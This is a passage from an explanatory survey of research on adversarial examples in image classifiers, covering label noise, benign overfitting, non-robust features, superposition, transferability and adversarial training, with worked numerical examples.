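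In a plot of the network's internal representations of the images, most of the adversarial examples were close to mislabelled training images. For example, the altered 0s that the network classified as 1 were near the training 0s labelled 1. There were far fewer adversarial examples after 20 training iterations, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than after 160, when it had fitted all the labels. The positions of the adversarial examples suggest that the wrong labels were responsible for many of them, although longer training can change other things too.

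The pattern was similar on the full MNIST dataset. As Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to more of the training images, the robust error of a convolutional network rose sharply, while its ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

### Which examples adversarial training leaves unfitted

If fitting wrong labels makes a network vulnerable, a robust network should fit fewer of them. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted all the labels. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

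The adversarially trained network fitted almost all the untouched labels, but also most of the wrong ones. Randomising 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training labels affects 9,000 images. About 900 of those would get the right label by chance, leaving about 8,100 wrong labels, and the network failed to fit at most 994 of them.

Sanyal and colleagues also found mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. Ordinary networks fitted these wrong labels, but adversarially trained networks did not. The researchers found the images by looking at the adversarially trained networks' mistakes on the training data, so the finding doesn't show how many other wrong labels those networks had fitted.

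Adversarial training also fails to fit some correctly labelled examples. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on unaltered images. The limit is on the total length of the change to an image during training.

| Limit in training | 0 (ordinary training) | 0.25 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.98 | 97.23 | 86.03 |
| Test accuracy | 95.25 | 92.77 | 81.62 |

On CIFAR-10, the training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified but an ordinary network classified correctly had higher memorisation scores than average. Some closely resembled test images on which the two networks differed in the same way. This fits Feldman's argument that a learning algorithm cannot distinguish a rare type of image from a mislabelled one when the training set contains only one example. A network that memorises neither may be more robust, but it is less accurate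 on the rare types.

### How much data the guarantee needs

Real images may not fall into dense balls that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed this assumption. They take any bounded region of inputs and count the balls needed to cover it, each with a radius of half the adversary's limit. If N balls are enough and the region holds a share μ of the distribution, then

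m ≥ 8N / (μ × η) × ln(2N / δ)

training examples guarantee a robust error of at least μ/4, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the ten regions above, this requires about 48,000 examples instead of 5,300, and it guarantees a robust error of only 25%. In return, it applies to any distribution.

For real images, N can be enormous. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering all possible MNIST images for an attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.2 would require about 10^784 examples, yet experiments show the effect with 50,000. A smaller region might need far fewer balls, but the effect of the attack's size does not fit the theorem either. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, robust error reached about 80% with 70% label noise at an attack limit of 0.001, and with 10% noise at a limit of 0.004. If the theorem explained these results, quadrupling the limit would divide the noise needed by 4^k, where k is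 the dimension of the data. The noise fell by a factor of seven, so k would be about 1.4, far too low for photographs.

The radius in the original theorem causes a similar problem. In the experiment with noisy copies of two digits, the pixel noise had a variance of 1 at its highest level, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At that level, a ball around a digit needs a radius of about 3.3, measured by the largest change to any pixel, to hold half of the digit's noisy copies. The theorem then covers attacks of up to 6.6, but the experiment limited them to 0.25. The result agrees with the theorem's prediction, but the theorem doesn't explain why such small changes were enough.

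A better proof cannot close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples and still have a robust error close to zero. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, that is about 19 trillion examples. The examples are so far apart that the classifier can confine each wrong label to a tiny area that few other inputs come near.

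Paleka and Sanyal suspect that neural networks' mistakes spread beyond small regions around the mislabelled points. In their illustration, all the data lie on a horizontal line. One classifier is wrong only in very short intervals around the mislabelled points. A second classifier gives the same answers on the line, but just above it the wrong regions widen, like the top of a T. An adversary can therefore make the second classifier fail on many ordinary inputs by moving them slightly upwards. It is still a conjecture that trained networks generally behave like the second classifier and so need much less data to become vulnerable.

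### Random mistakes and human mistakes

The theorems assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Such random noise is nearly as harmful as poisoning, in which an adversary chooses which mislabelled examples to insert. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random noise at the same rate causes at least half as much robust error as the best poisoning, if the attack radius is twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

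However, people tend to mislabel unusual examples. Suppose half of all inputs fall evenly into 10 common regions, and the other half into 1,000 rare ones. A wrong label in a common region can expose 5% of the inputs to attack, but one in a rare region exposes only 0.05%. If the classifier confines each mistake to the region where it occurs, 100 wrong labels in rare regions expose no more inputs than a single one in a common region.

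Paleka and Sanyal tested this on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people had labelled each image and the majority label was used. About 9% of the labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on CIFAR-100. They trained networks until they fitted all of these labels, and trained others on random label errors at the same rates. Random errors led to a higher robust error than human mistakes on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

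The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images also had higher memorisation scores than average, which supports the explanation that they are unusual. Experiments with random labels therefore probably overstate the harm that labelling mistakes do in ordinary datasets. They are a better guide to what an attacker could achieve by corrupting the labels.

### Small errors and large weights

Benign overfitting can also make a model vulnerable without placing a wrong answer near every input. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of the features. When many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, they use the set with the smallest norm. They prove that, under conditions that make overfitting benign, the ordinary error goes to zero as the training set grows, while the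 error under attack goes to infinity. This happens even if the true function is robust.

Suppose, for illustration, that each input has a million minor features, each with a variance of 0.0001, so their total squared length is about 100. The model fits 1,000 training values with noise of variance 1. Fitting the noise in one example adds about 1/100 to the squared norm of the weights, so fitting all 1,000 adds about 10. On a new input, the effects of these weights mostly cancel out and add only about 0.001 to the mean squared error. But an attacker can choose a change to the input that makes the effects add up, so a change of length 1, a tenth of the length of the minor features, can move the prediction by √10, or about 3.2.

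If there are 2,000 training examples and four million minor features with the same total variance, the ordinary error due to noise halves to 0.0005, but the squared norm doubles to 20. If the training values contained no noise, the model's weights would be no larger than the true ones, so the model would remain robust.

Ridge regression penalises large weights and so reduces this vulnerability. But Hao and Zhang show that, under additional conditions, any penalty strong enough to keep the error under attack bounded makes the ordinary error fall much more slowly than it would without a penalty. They find a similar vulnerability in very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training.

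*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) extends this to every method that fits noisy training values exactly or very closely. Some of these methods learn as fast as the best methods that don't fit the noise when there is no attack, but in general none of them can once the attacker is allowed to change the inputs by more than a small threshold. One of the paper's simulations used 80 noisy points from a simple curve, with inputs between −2 and 2. The table gives the median squared error of the predictions.

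| Method | No attack | Inputs moved by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, which smooths out the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same curve, moved to within 0.3 of every training value | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Weighted average that passes through every training value | 0.093 | 0.827 |

The second method changes the smooth curve only at the training inputs, so it has the same ordinary error as the first. Peng and Yang also identify a "curse of sample size", where more data can make these methods less robust to an attack of fixed size because the fitted curve has more spikes.

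This result is also weak for images. With n examples in d dimensions, the error stops shrinking when the permitted change is of order n^(−1/d). For 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, that is 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constants. Peng and Yang apply their result to deep networks, but in so many dimensions it guarantees only that small pixel changes add at least a tiny amount of error.

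### When overfitting stays benign under attack

Some classifiers can fit wrong labels and remain robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers with adversarial training. The data has two classes, each clustered around its own centre, and a small fraction of the labels are wrong. The trained classifier fits all of the training labels, but its robust error can approach the noise rate, which is the lowest value possible because the test labels contain the same noise.

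Suppose a simpler classifier is trained on 50 examples in 100,000 dimensions, five of them with wrong labels. Each feature has random noise with a variance of 1, and the class centres are 63 apart. The classifier's weights are the sum of the training examples, with the sign reversed for those labelled as the second class, divided by 100,000. A correctly labelled training example scores about 1.4 towards its given label and a mislabelled one about 0.6, so the classifier fits both. A new input scores about 0.4 towards its true class. The norm of the weights is only 0.026, so an attacker would have to move the input by about 15 to change the answer.

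In this example, two inputs from the same class are typically about 447 apart, so moving an input onto a mislabelled example takes a much larger change than the 63 that separates the class centres. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem concerns changes large enough to reach a mislabelled example. Chen and colleagues allow only changes smaller than the margin between the classes, and their data have more dimensions than the square of the number of examples, which keeps the examples far apart.

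The classification result differs from Hao and Zhang's because the noise is smaller relative to the features. Their theorem requires the noise variance to be much larger than the total variance of the minor features divided by the number of examples. In the regression example above, the noise variance is 1 and this ratio is 0.1. In the classification example, the ratio is 2,000 but the noise in labels of ±1 has a variance of at most 1, so very small weights are enough to memorise the wrong labels.

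Chen and colleagues confirmed their result in simulations with 50 training examples and 10% label noise. As the number of dimensions grew, robust error fell steadily towards 10% if the distance between the classes grew fast enough, but began to rise again if that distance grew too slowly. On real photographs, long adversarial training often causes robust overfitting instead.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the positive result to a simplified vision transformer, an image network built on the same design as language models. Its theorem doesn't show that such a network can memorise wrong labels and stay robust, because the noise is in parts of the image and every label is correct.

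### How much of the vulnerability comes from noise

Sanyal and colleagues say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them, and that removing the wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. In one experiment, they trained two networks on the same CIFAR-100 images, one labelled with the dataset's broad categories and the other with its 100 narrower classes. They then added up the second network's scores within each broad category. The second network had a lower robust error at every attack size they tested. Its labels encouraged it to learn finer distinctions between the images, so its greater robustness probably came from the features it learned.

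## Do adversarial examples come from overfitting or from features that really predict?

A classifier can be open to attack even if every training label is correct and the training data is unlimited. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this with an artificial task in which the most accurate classifier possible, which has neither memorised nor overfitted its training data, fails almost completely under a small attack.

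### Ten thousand weak features

The label in this task is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a small multiple of the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the multiple is 0.03. One weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03 times the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

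An adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift all the weak ones against the label. Their mean goes from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label, so they look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The sign of their average then matches the label 0.13% of the time.

With unlimited data, a learner could find the most accurate rule for this task, which combines both kinds of feature. In that rule, the weak features together typically count about six times as much as the strong one. The rule is right 99.95% of the time without an attack and about 0.6% of the time under the same shift. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time in both cases, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

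Tsipras and colleagues prove that every very accurate classifier has this problem. With +1 as cow and −1 as camel, some inputs have a strong feature that indicates a cow and weak features that look like a camel's. This combination occurs in 5% of camels without an attack and in 95% of cows under attack. A classifier that labels a tenth of these inputs "cow" therefore gets 0.5% of ordinary camels wrong and 9.5% of attacked cows right, a ratio of 19. No other kind of input has a higher ratio, so accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the ordinary error. That limit is 19% for a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy and 76% for one with 96%.

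This trade-off depends on the task. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues generalise this example with two measures. A feature's usefulness is its average agreement with the label, and its robust usefulness is its average agreement after the worst permitted change to each input. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 so that features can be compared.

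The strong feature has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and a robust usefulness of 0.84 if the adversary can shift it by 0.06. The average of the weak features also counts as a single feature. Scaled to a variance of 1, it has a usefulness of about 0.95 and a robust usefulness of about −0.95. Ordinary training can therefore favour the average, even though an adversary can completely reverse that feature.

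### Removing the non-robust features from a dataset

Nobody can list the features of a photograph in this way, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. In their first experiment, they built a new version of the CIFAR-10 training set:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially, so that it relied mostly on robust features.
2. For each training image, they recorded the activity in the network's last layer before the output.
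3. They took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity.
4. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image whose activity it now matched.

Because the starting image was random, anything left over from it should be unrelated to the new label, and only the features used by the robust network should still predict that label. The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built another set by matching the adjusted images to the activity of an ordinary network instead.

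The table gives percent accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The attack limits cap the total length of the change to an image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training images | Training method | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Matched to the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
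| Matched to an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing the images alone raised accuracy at the smaller limit from 4.49% to 48.20%, so ordinary training doesn't always produce a network this fragile. The control set gave no such improvement, so the adjustment process by itself doesn't create robustness. Training networks with other designs on these images gave the same results, which suggests the images didn't simply encode the first network's weights.

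The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether it was robust at all. They repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. At the same limit of 0.5, accuracy was 18.9%, not far below the original result. Accuracy was 12.4% when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255, but a lower figure is expected because this allows a total change of up to 0.87. Networks that learned from the images without labels had almost no robustness, at 0.2% for one method and 2.7% for another. Li and colleagues conclude that the data cannot be the only source of the vulnerability.

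### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain features that also predict the labels of ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a cat might still look like a cat but be labelled "deer" and carry a faint pattern that the network associates with deer. To a person, the whole dataset appears mislabelled.

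They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary test images with their correct labels. In one version, they chose the target class at random. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so all the cats became "deer" and all the deer became "dog", for example. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups of animals. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

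| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The networks did far better, although no person could have learned the correct labels from the training images.

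Overfitting doesn't easily explain this result. Suppose the first network had memorised accidents in its training sample, such as a scratch on one photograph of a cow. An adversarial change towards "cow" might then add a similar scratch. A second network could learn that scratches mean "cow", but this wouldn't help it classify new photographs, so its test accuracy would stay near chance.

The version with fixed targets is the stricter test. A network that learned only the visible features from this dataset would call every ordinary cat a deer, for example, and its accuracy would be about 0%. The trained network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so it must have learned enough from the faint patterns to overcome the visible features on those images.

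### Leakage and bugs

In a 2019 discussion of these experiments in the online journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh pointed out that the changes might also carry some of the target class's robust features. This "robust feature leakage" could account for some of the accuracy with random targets. Ilyas and colleagues accept that leakage exists but say it provides little accuracy. Leakage is a less likely explanation for the accuracy with fixed targets, because the robust features in that version mostly point to the wrong class.

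In another reply, Goh showed that the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature includes features that don't fit the intended idea, such as the sum of a robust, useful score and a fragile score that predicts nothing. Suppose body shape always gives +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and a pattern of pixel noise gives a score that averages 0 for both animals. If an adversary can shift the noise score by 2, the sum has a usefulness of 1 and a robust usefulness of −1, before rescaling. It therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, although the part that an adversary can change contains no information about the animal. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network trained on changes to such a feature would not have learned to classify ordinary images, so their second experiment must have involved more than features of this kind.

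Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by constructing adversarial examples that fool a network but contain no useful features, so another network can't learn to classify ordinary images from them. The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper seems to rule out such examples, which are just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes, but argue that it will persist as long as training lets networks use fragile features that predict well.

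### What the non-robust features are

The relabelling experiment doesn't show what the faint patterns are. They might be artefacts of the dataset with no connection to the animal, or small parts of things that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many are parts of recognisable patterns, and describe them as entangled with robust features.

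To test this, they trained networks on relabelled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, then tested the networks on images rebuilt to contain only the features that a robust network uses. If the networks had learned only separate artefacts, the rebuilt images would contain nothing they could use. The table gives the range of accuracy across sets rebuilt with four robust networks, each trained against a different size of attack. ImageNet-9 is a low-resolution version of Restricted ImageNet.

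| Test images | Random targets | Fixed targets | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet-9 | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% | 11.1% |

Accuracy for fixed targets on CIFAR-10 is only slightly above chance, but robust features should have pushed it below chance, so even this small excess is some evidence of entanglement. The evidence from ImageNet-9 is stronger. Both results depend on the assumption that adjusting an image to match the robust network doesn't also add other features that predict the label. If it does, the accuracy could come from those features instead.

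Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful beyond learning from labels. They used three methods that learn a representation of images without labels: one learns to give altered copies of the same picture similar representations, another fills in hidden patches, and the third is a diffusion model. They trained each method on images built, as in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, to contain only robust or only non-robust features, and then trained a linear classifier on the resulting representation. To allow for differences between the methods, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

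On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method, including ordinary training with labels, was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 when a network learned from labels but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. For robust features, the ratios were 0.880 with labels and 0.861 with a diffusion model.

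Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a label. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning and not real features. The evidence that they are shortcuts of this kind is stronger than the evidence that they aren't real features. A method that never sees the labels gains little by recording a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. The relabelling experiment indicates that such a pattern can still really predict the label, even if it carries little other information about the picture.

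### Superposition

These experiments locate the fragile features in the data. A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores features. Researchers often assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity, and reads the feature by measuring how far the activity extends in that direction. A space of 100 dimensions has room for at most 100 mutually perpendicular directions. A network that stores more than 100 features in that space must use some directions that aren't perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly changes the readings of others, which is called interference.

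Superposition works well on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once. Suppose a feature shares its 100 dimensions with 400 others, each overlapping with it by 0.1 in one direction or the other, which is typical of random directions in that space. An ordinary input that fully activates four of the others would typically change the first feature's reading by about 0.2. An adversary could instead change all 400 by just 0.025 each, choosing the signs so that the effects add up. The reading then changes by 400 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if the feature itself had become fully active.

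Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active, since networks store more features when fewer are active at once. Because these networks reconstruct inputs instead of classifying them, a network counts as easier to attack if a small input change causes a larger reconstruction error. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

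Gorton and Lewis had no direct way to measure or change superposition in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders did this more accurately for networks trained against stronger attacks, which suggests that those networks had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another reason for the improvement, but there may still be one.

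They also found that PGD attacks on ResNet18 raised the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. An attack that works through interference should cause the increase seen under PGD, but an attack that adds many faint predictive features to an image might cause it too.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

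Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) made a more exact prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. To move an input from one class to another, the best attack should change each value in proportion to how closely its direction in that layer lines up with the target class's direction minus the original class's.

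For example, suppose there are four classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 3 lie in opposite directions, and classes 2 and 4 lie in opposite directions at right angles to them. The score for class 1 is then the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and the score for class 2 is the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4. The table shows an attack that changes each value by 0.06.

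| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score before the attack | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Score after the attack | 0.38 | 0.42 | −0.38 | −0.42 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, so the correct label is unchanged, but class 2 now has the highest score. Half of the attack changes classes 3 and 4, which seem unrelated to the choice between 1 and 2.

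Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks PGD found with the predicted ones, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

They also trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they predicted from the output weights how much the change would raise or lower every class's score, then compared this with the effect of the pixel changes. They left out the original and target classes, which a successful attack has to affect. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. Interference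 therefore explains the form of these attacks well when the network has to compress the classes severely, and much less well when it doesn't. This compression also reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 58.7%, so few people would use such a network in practice.

### Are the two explanations rivals?

Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues make the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient to cause them but not necessary, and that their account complements explanations based on data.

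The artificial tasks support the modest claim. In the task with 10,000 weak features, the most accurate classifier is vulnerable no matter how a network stores the features, so removing superposition would not make it robust. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, networks with enough dimensions learned a classifier that was both accurate and robust, so compression alone caused the vulnerability in that task. A network trained on photographs could be vulnerable for both reasons.

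The accounts differ over what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define fragility by the feature, the data and the changes an adversary may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction interferes with the directions that determine the network's answer.

Gorton and Lewis also explain the relabelling experiment by proposing that adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of features that are useful on their own. The four-class example fits this explanation, since the attack towards class 2 adds some real evidence for class 2, which a new network could learn from. They don't test the explanation. A decisive test would reduce superposition in a realistic image network, leave the data unchanged, and measure how much harder the network became to attack.

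### More data

If overfitting were the whole cause, enough training data would remove the vulnerability. In an earlier theory of this kind, by Schmidt and colleagues, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs many more. Ilyas and colleagues see no contradiction with their own account, because a robust classifier has to discard the non-robust features and so gets less information from each example. But they note that adversarial examples in that theory generally can't serve as training examples of the target class, although they did in the relabelling experiment.

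The weak-features task shows how the two causes can combine. A simple classifier could ignore the strong feature and weight each of the 10,000 weak ones by its average product with the label in the training set. With few examples, these weights are mostly random noise. The last column of the table gives the shift per feature that reduces this classifier's typical score to zero when the adversary chooses the direction of each shift based on the weights.

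| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Shift needed per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.6% | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 99.87% | 0.030 |

More data makes the attack harder at first because it removes noise from the weights. The improvement stops at 0.03, the strength of the weak features. By then the vulnerability due to overfitting is gone, and the rest comes from features that really predict the label.

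The superposition account leads to no simple prediction about the effect of more data from the same source. Stevinson and colleagues found that how features are arranged depends on which ones tend to occur together, and a larger sample would not change that. A network with too few dimensions would still have to compress its features.

### Transfer between models

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network other than the one it was made for. Overfitting to accidents of a single training sample should rarely produce examples that transfer, because a network trained on another sample would fit different accidents. But in the weak-features task, shifting every weak feature against the label defeats any classifier that relies on those features, whichever sample it was trained on.

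Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five network designs on the relabelled images with fixed targets, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that then scored highest on ordinary test images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when they had been trained in the ordinary way. This suggests that these designs shared more of the ResNet-50's non-robust features. Nakkiran's adversarial examples fit the same pattern, since they didn't transfer to other networks, and other networks trained on them learned nothing useful.

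Li and colleagues found, however, that adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. The fragile features a network picks up seem to depend more on how it is trained than on its design.

Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust networks are the best source of transferable attacks. They trained ResNet-50 networks against changes of different sizes and used each network to create attacks whose total change was at most 2. Attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer largely failed to transfer from an ordinary network, but succeeded much more often when the source had been trained against changes of about 1/16. Attacks meant to produce any wrong answer improved only slightly. They argue that ordinary networks learn different selections of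 the many small patterns in the data, while slightly robust networks learn features that more networks share. An attack 32 times larger than the training changes can still alter those features.

If the superposition account is right, attacks should transfer between networks that arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement in an artificial task with seven classes in two dimensions by changing which inputs tended to be active together. With unrelated inputs, networks trained from different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours were often active together, every network learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. The features in photographs are also related, so networks trained on the same photographs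 may share much of their interference. In the vision transformers, the pattern of overlap between classes was similar across seeds.

### Regularisation

If overfitting causes adversarial examples, methods that reduce it, such as weight decay, should make a network more robust. Tanay and Griffin recommend regularisation for this reason in an earlier theory, which Ilyas and colleagues discuss. Regularisation does help against fitted label noise, as ridge regression did in Hao and Zhang's analysis.

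A penalty on the squared weights may not make a classifier harder to attack when it relies on features that really predict the label. Suppose a classifier has learned equal weights for the 10,000 weak features from unlimited data. The penalty shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, so the classifier gives the same answers as before and is just as easy to attack.

Restricting the use of weak features can work better. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST without adversarial training, using only features fairly well correlated with the label. These classifiers were robust. As the researchers added weaker features, ordinary accuracy rose and robustness fell.

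Under the superposition account, weight decay could even do harm, because it encourages networks to use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with no narrow layer and varied the weight decay. With the least weight decay, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's representation of the images, and the correlation between predicted and actual attacks was 0.14. With 20 times as much, six dimensions were enough and the correlation rose to 0.79. The correlation measures how closely attacks follow the interference, not how often they succeed, so it is unclear whether the extra weight decay made the networks easier to fool.

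## How much of the gap does adversarial training close?

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training, the standard defence against small changes to the input, minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. It looks for the weights with the lowest value of:

average over training examples of (the highest loss within distance ε of the example)

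Researchers call adversarial training a min-max problem because the attacker changes the input to maximise the loss, and the defender adjusts the weights to minimise that maximum.

### One training step

Each step of adversarial training alters the inputs to raise the loss, then updates the weights. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies a body-shape score by 2 and a coat-texture score by 3, adds the results and outputs "cow" if the total is positive. One training photograph of a cow has a shape score of 0.5 and a texture score of 0.2, so its total is 1.6 and its logarithmic loss is 0.18. The attacker may change each score by up to 0.1.

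1. The attack lowers the scores to 0.4 and 0.1. The total falls to 1.1 and the loss rises to 0.29.
2. Gradient descent raises each weight in proportion to the altered score, so the shape weight grows four times as much as the texture weight. With the original photograph, it would have grown only 2.5 times as much.

Over many steps, this moves the classifier towards features that a small change cannot erase.

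The worst change is easy to find for a linear classifier, but for a neural network, training usually relies on PGD, the attack that Sanyal and colleagues used in their experiments with noisy labels. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to eight of the 255 brightness levels. A typical attack starts from a random permitted change, then moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back anything beyond the limit, and repeats this ten times. Training updates the weights only after the attack finishes, so each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

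### The gap returns on new images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared adversarial training on two datasets in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90% on test images and only slightly higher on training images. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was about 50 percentage points lower. That test accuracy, 47%, was the best published result at the time.

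The same network classified about 87% of the unaltered test images correctly, though the paper reports this figure as the error rate, evidently by mistake. The network therefore misclassified about 13% of the images without any attack, and the attack adds the other 40 points of its 53% robust error.

The network could resist attacks on the images it had trained on. The attacks in training and testing were also of the same kind, so an unfamiliar attack cannot explain the difference. The difference comes mostly from the sampling part of the robust loss, because the network learned defences for particular training images that do not work on new ones.

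### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a robust network of the usual kind. They support this with the theory mentioned earlier, which is about a simple artificial task.

Suppose each input has 10,000 features and a label of +1 or −1. Each feature is either the label or its negative, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner doesn't know which features use the negative. A simple method is to multiply one training example by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The score of a new input then averages about 10,000 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier gets about one input in 20,000 wrong.

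An attacker who can change every feature by 0.25 lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4.1. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 10,200, and the classifier gets roughly half of the inputs wrong. Averaging three examples removes some of this noise, which reduces the average size to about 2.4 and the robust error to below 1%.

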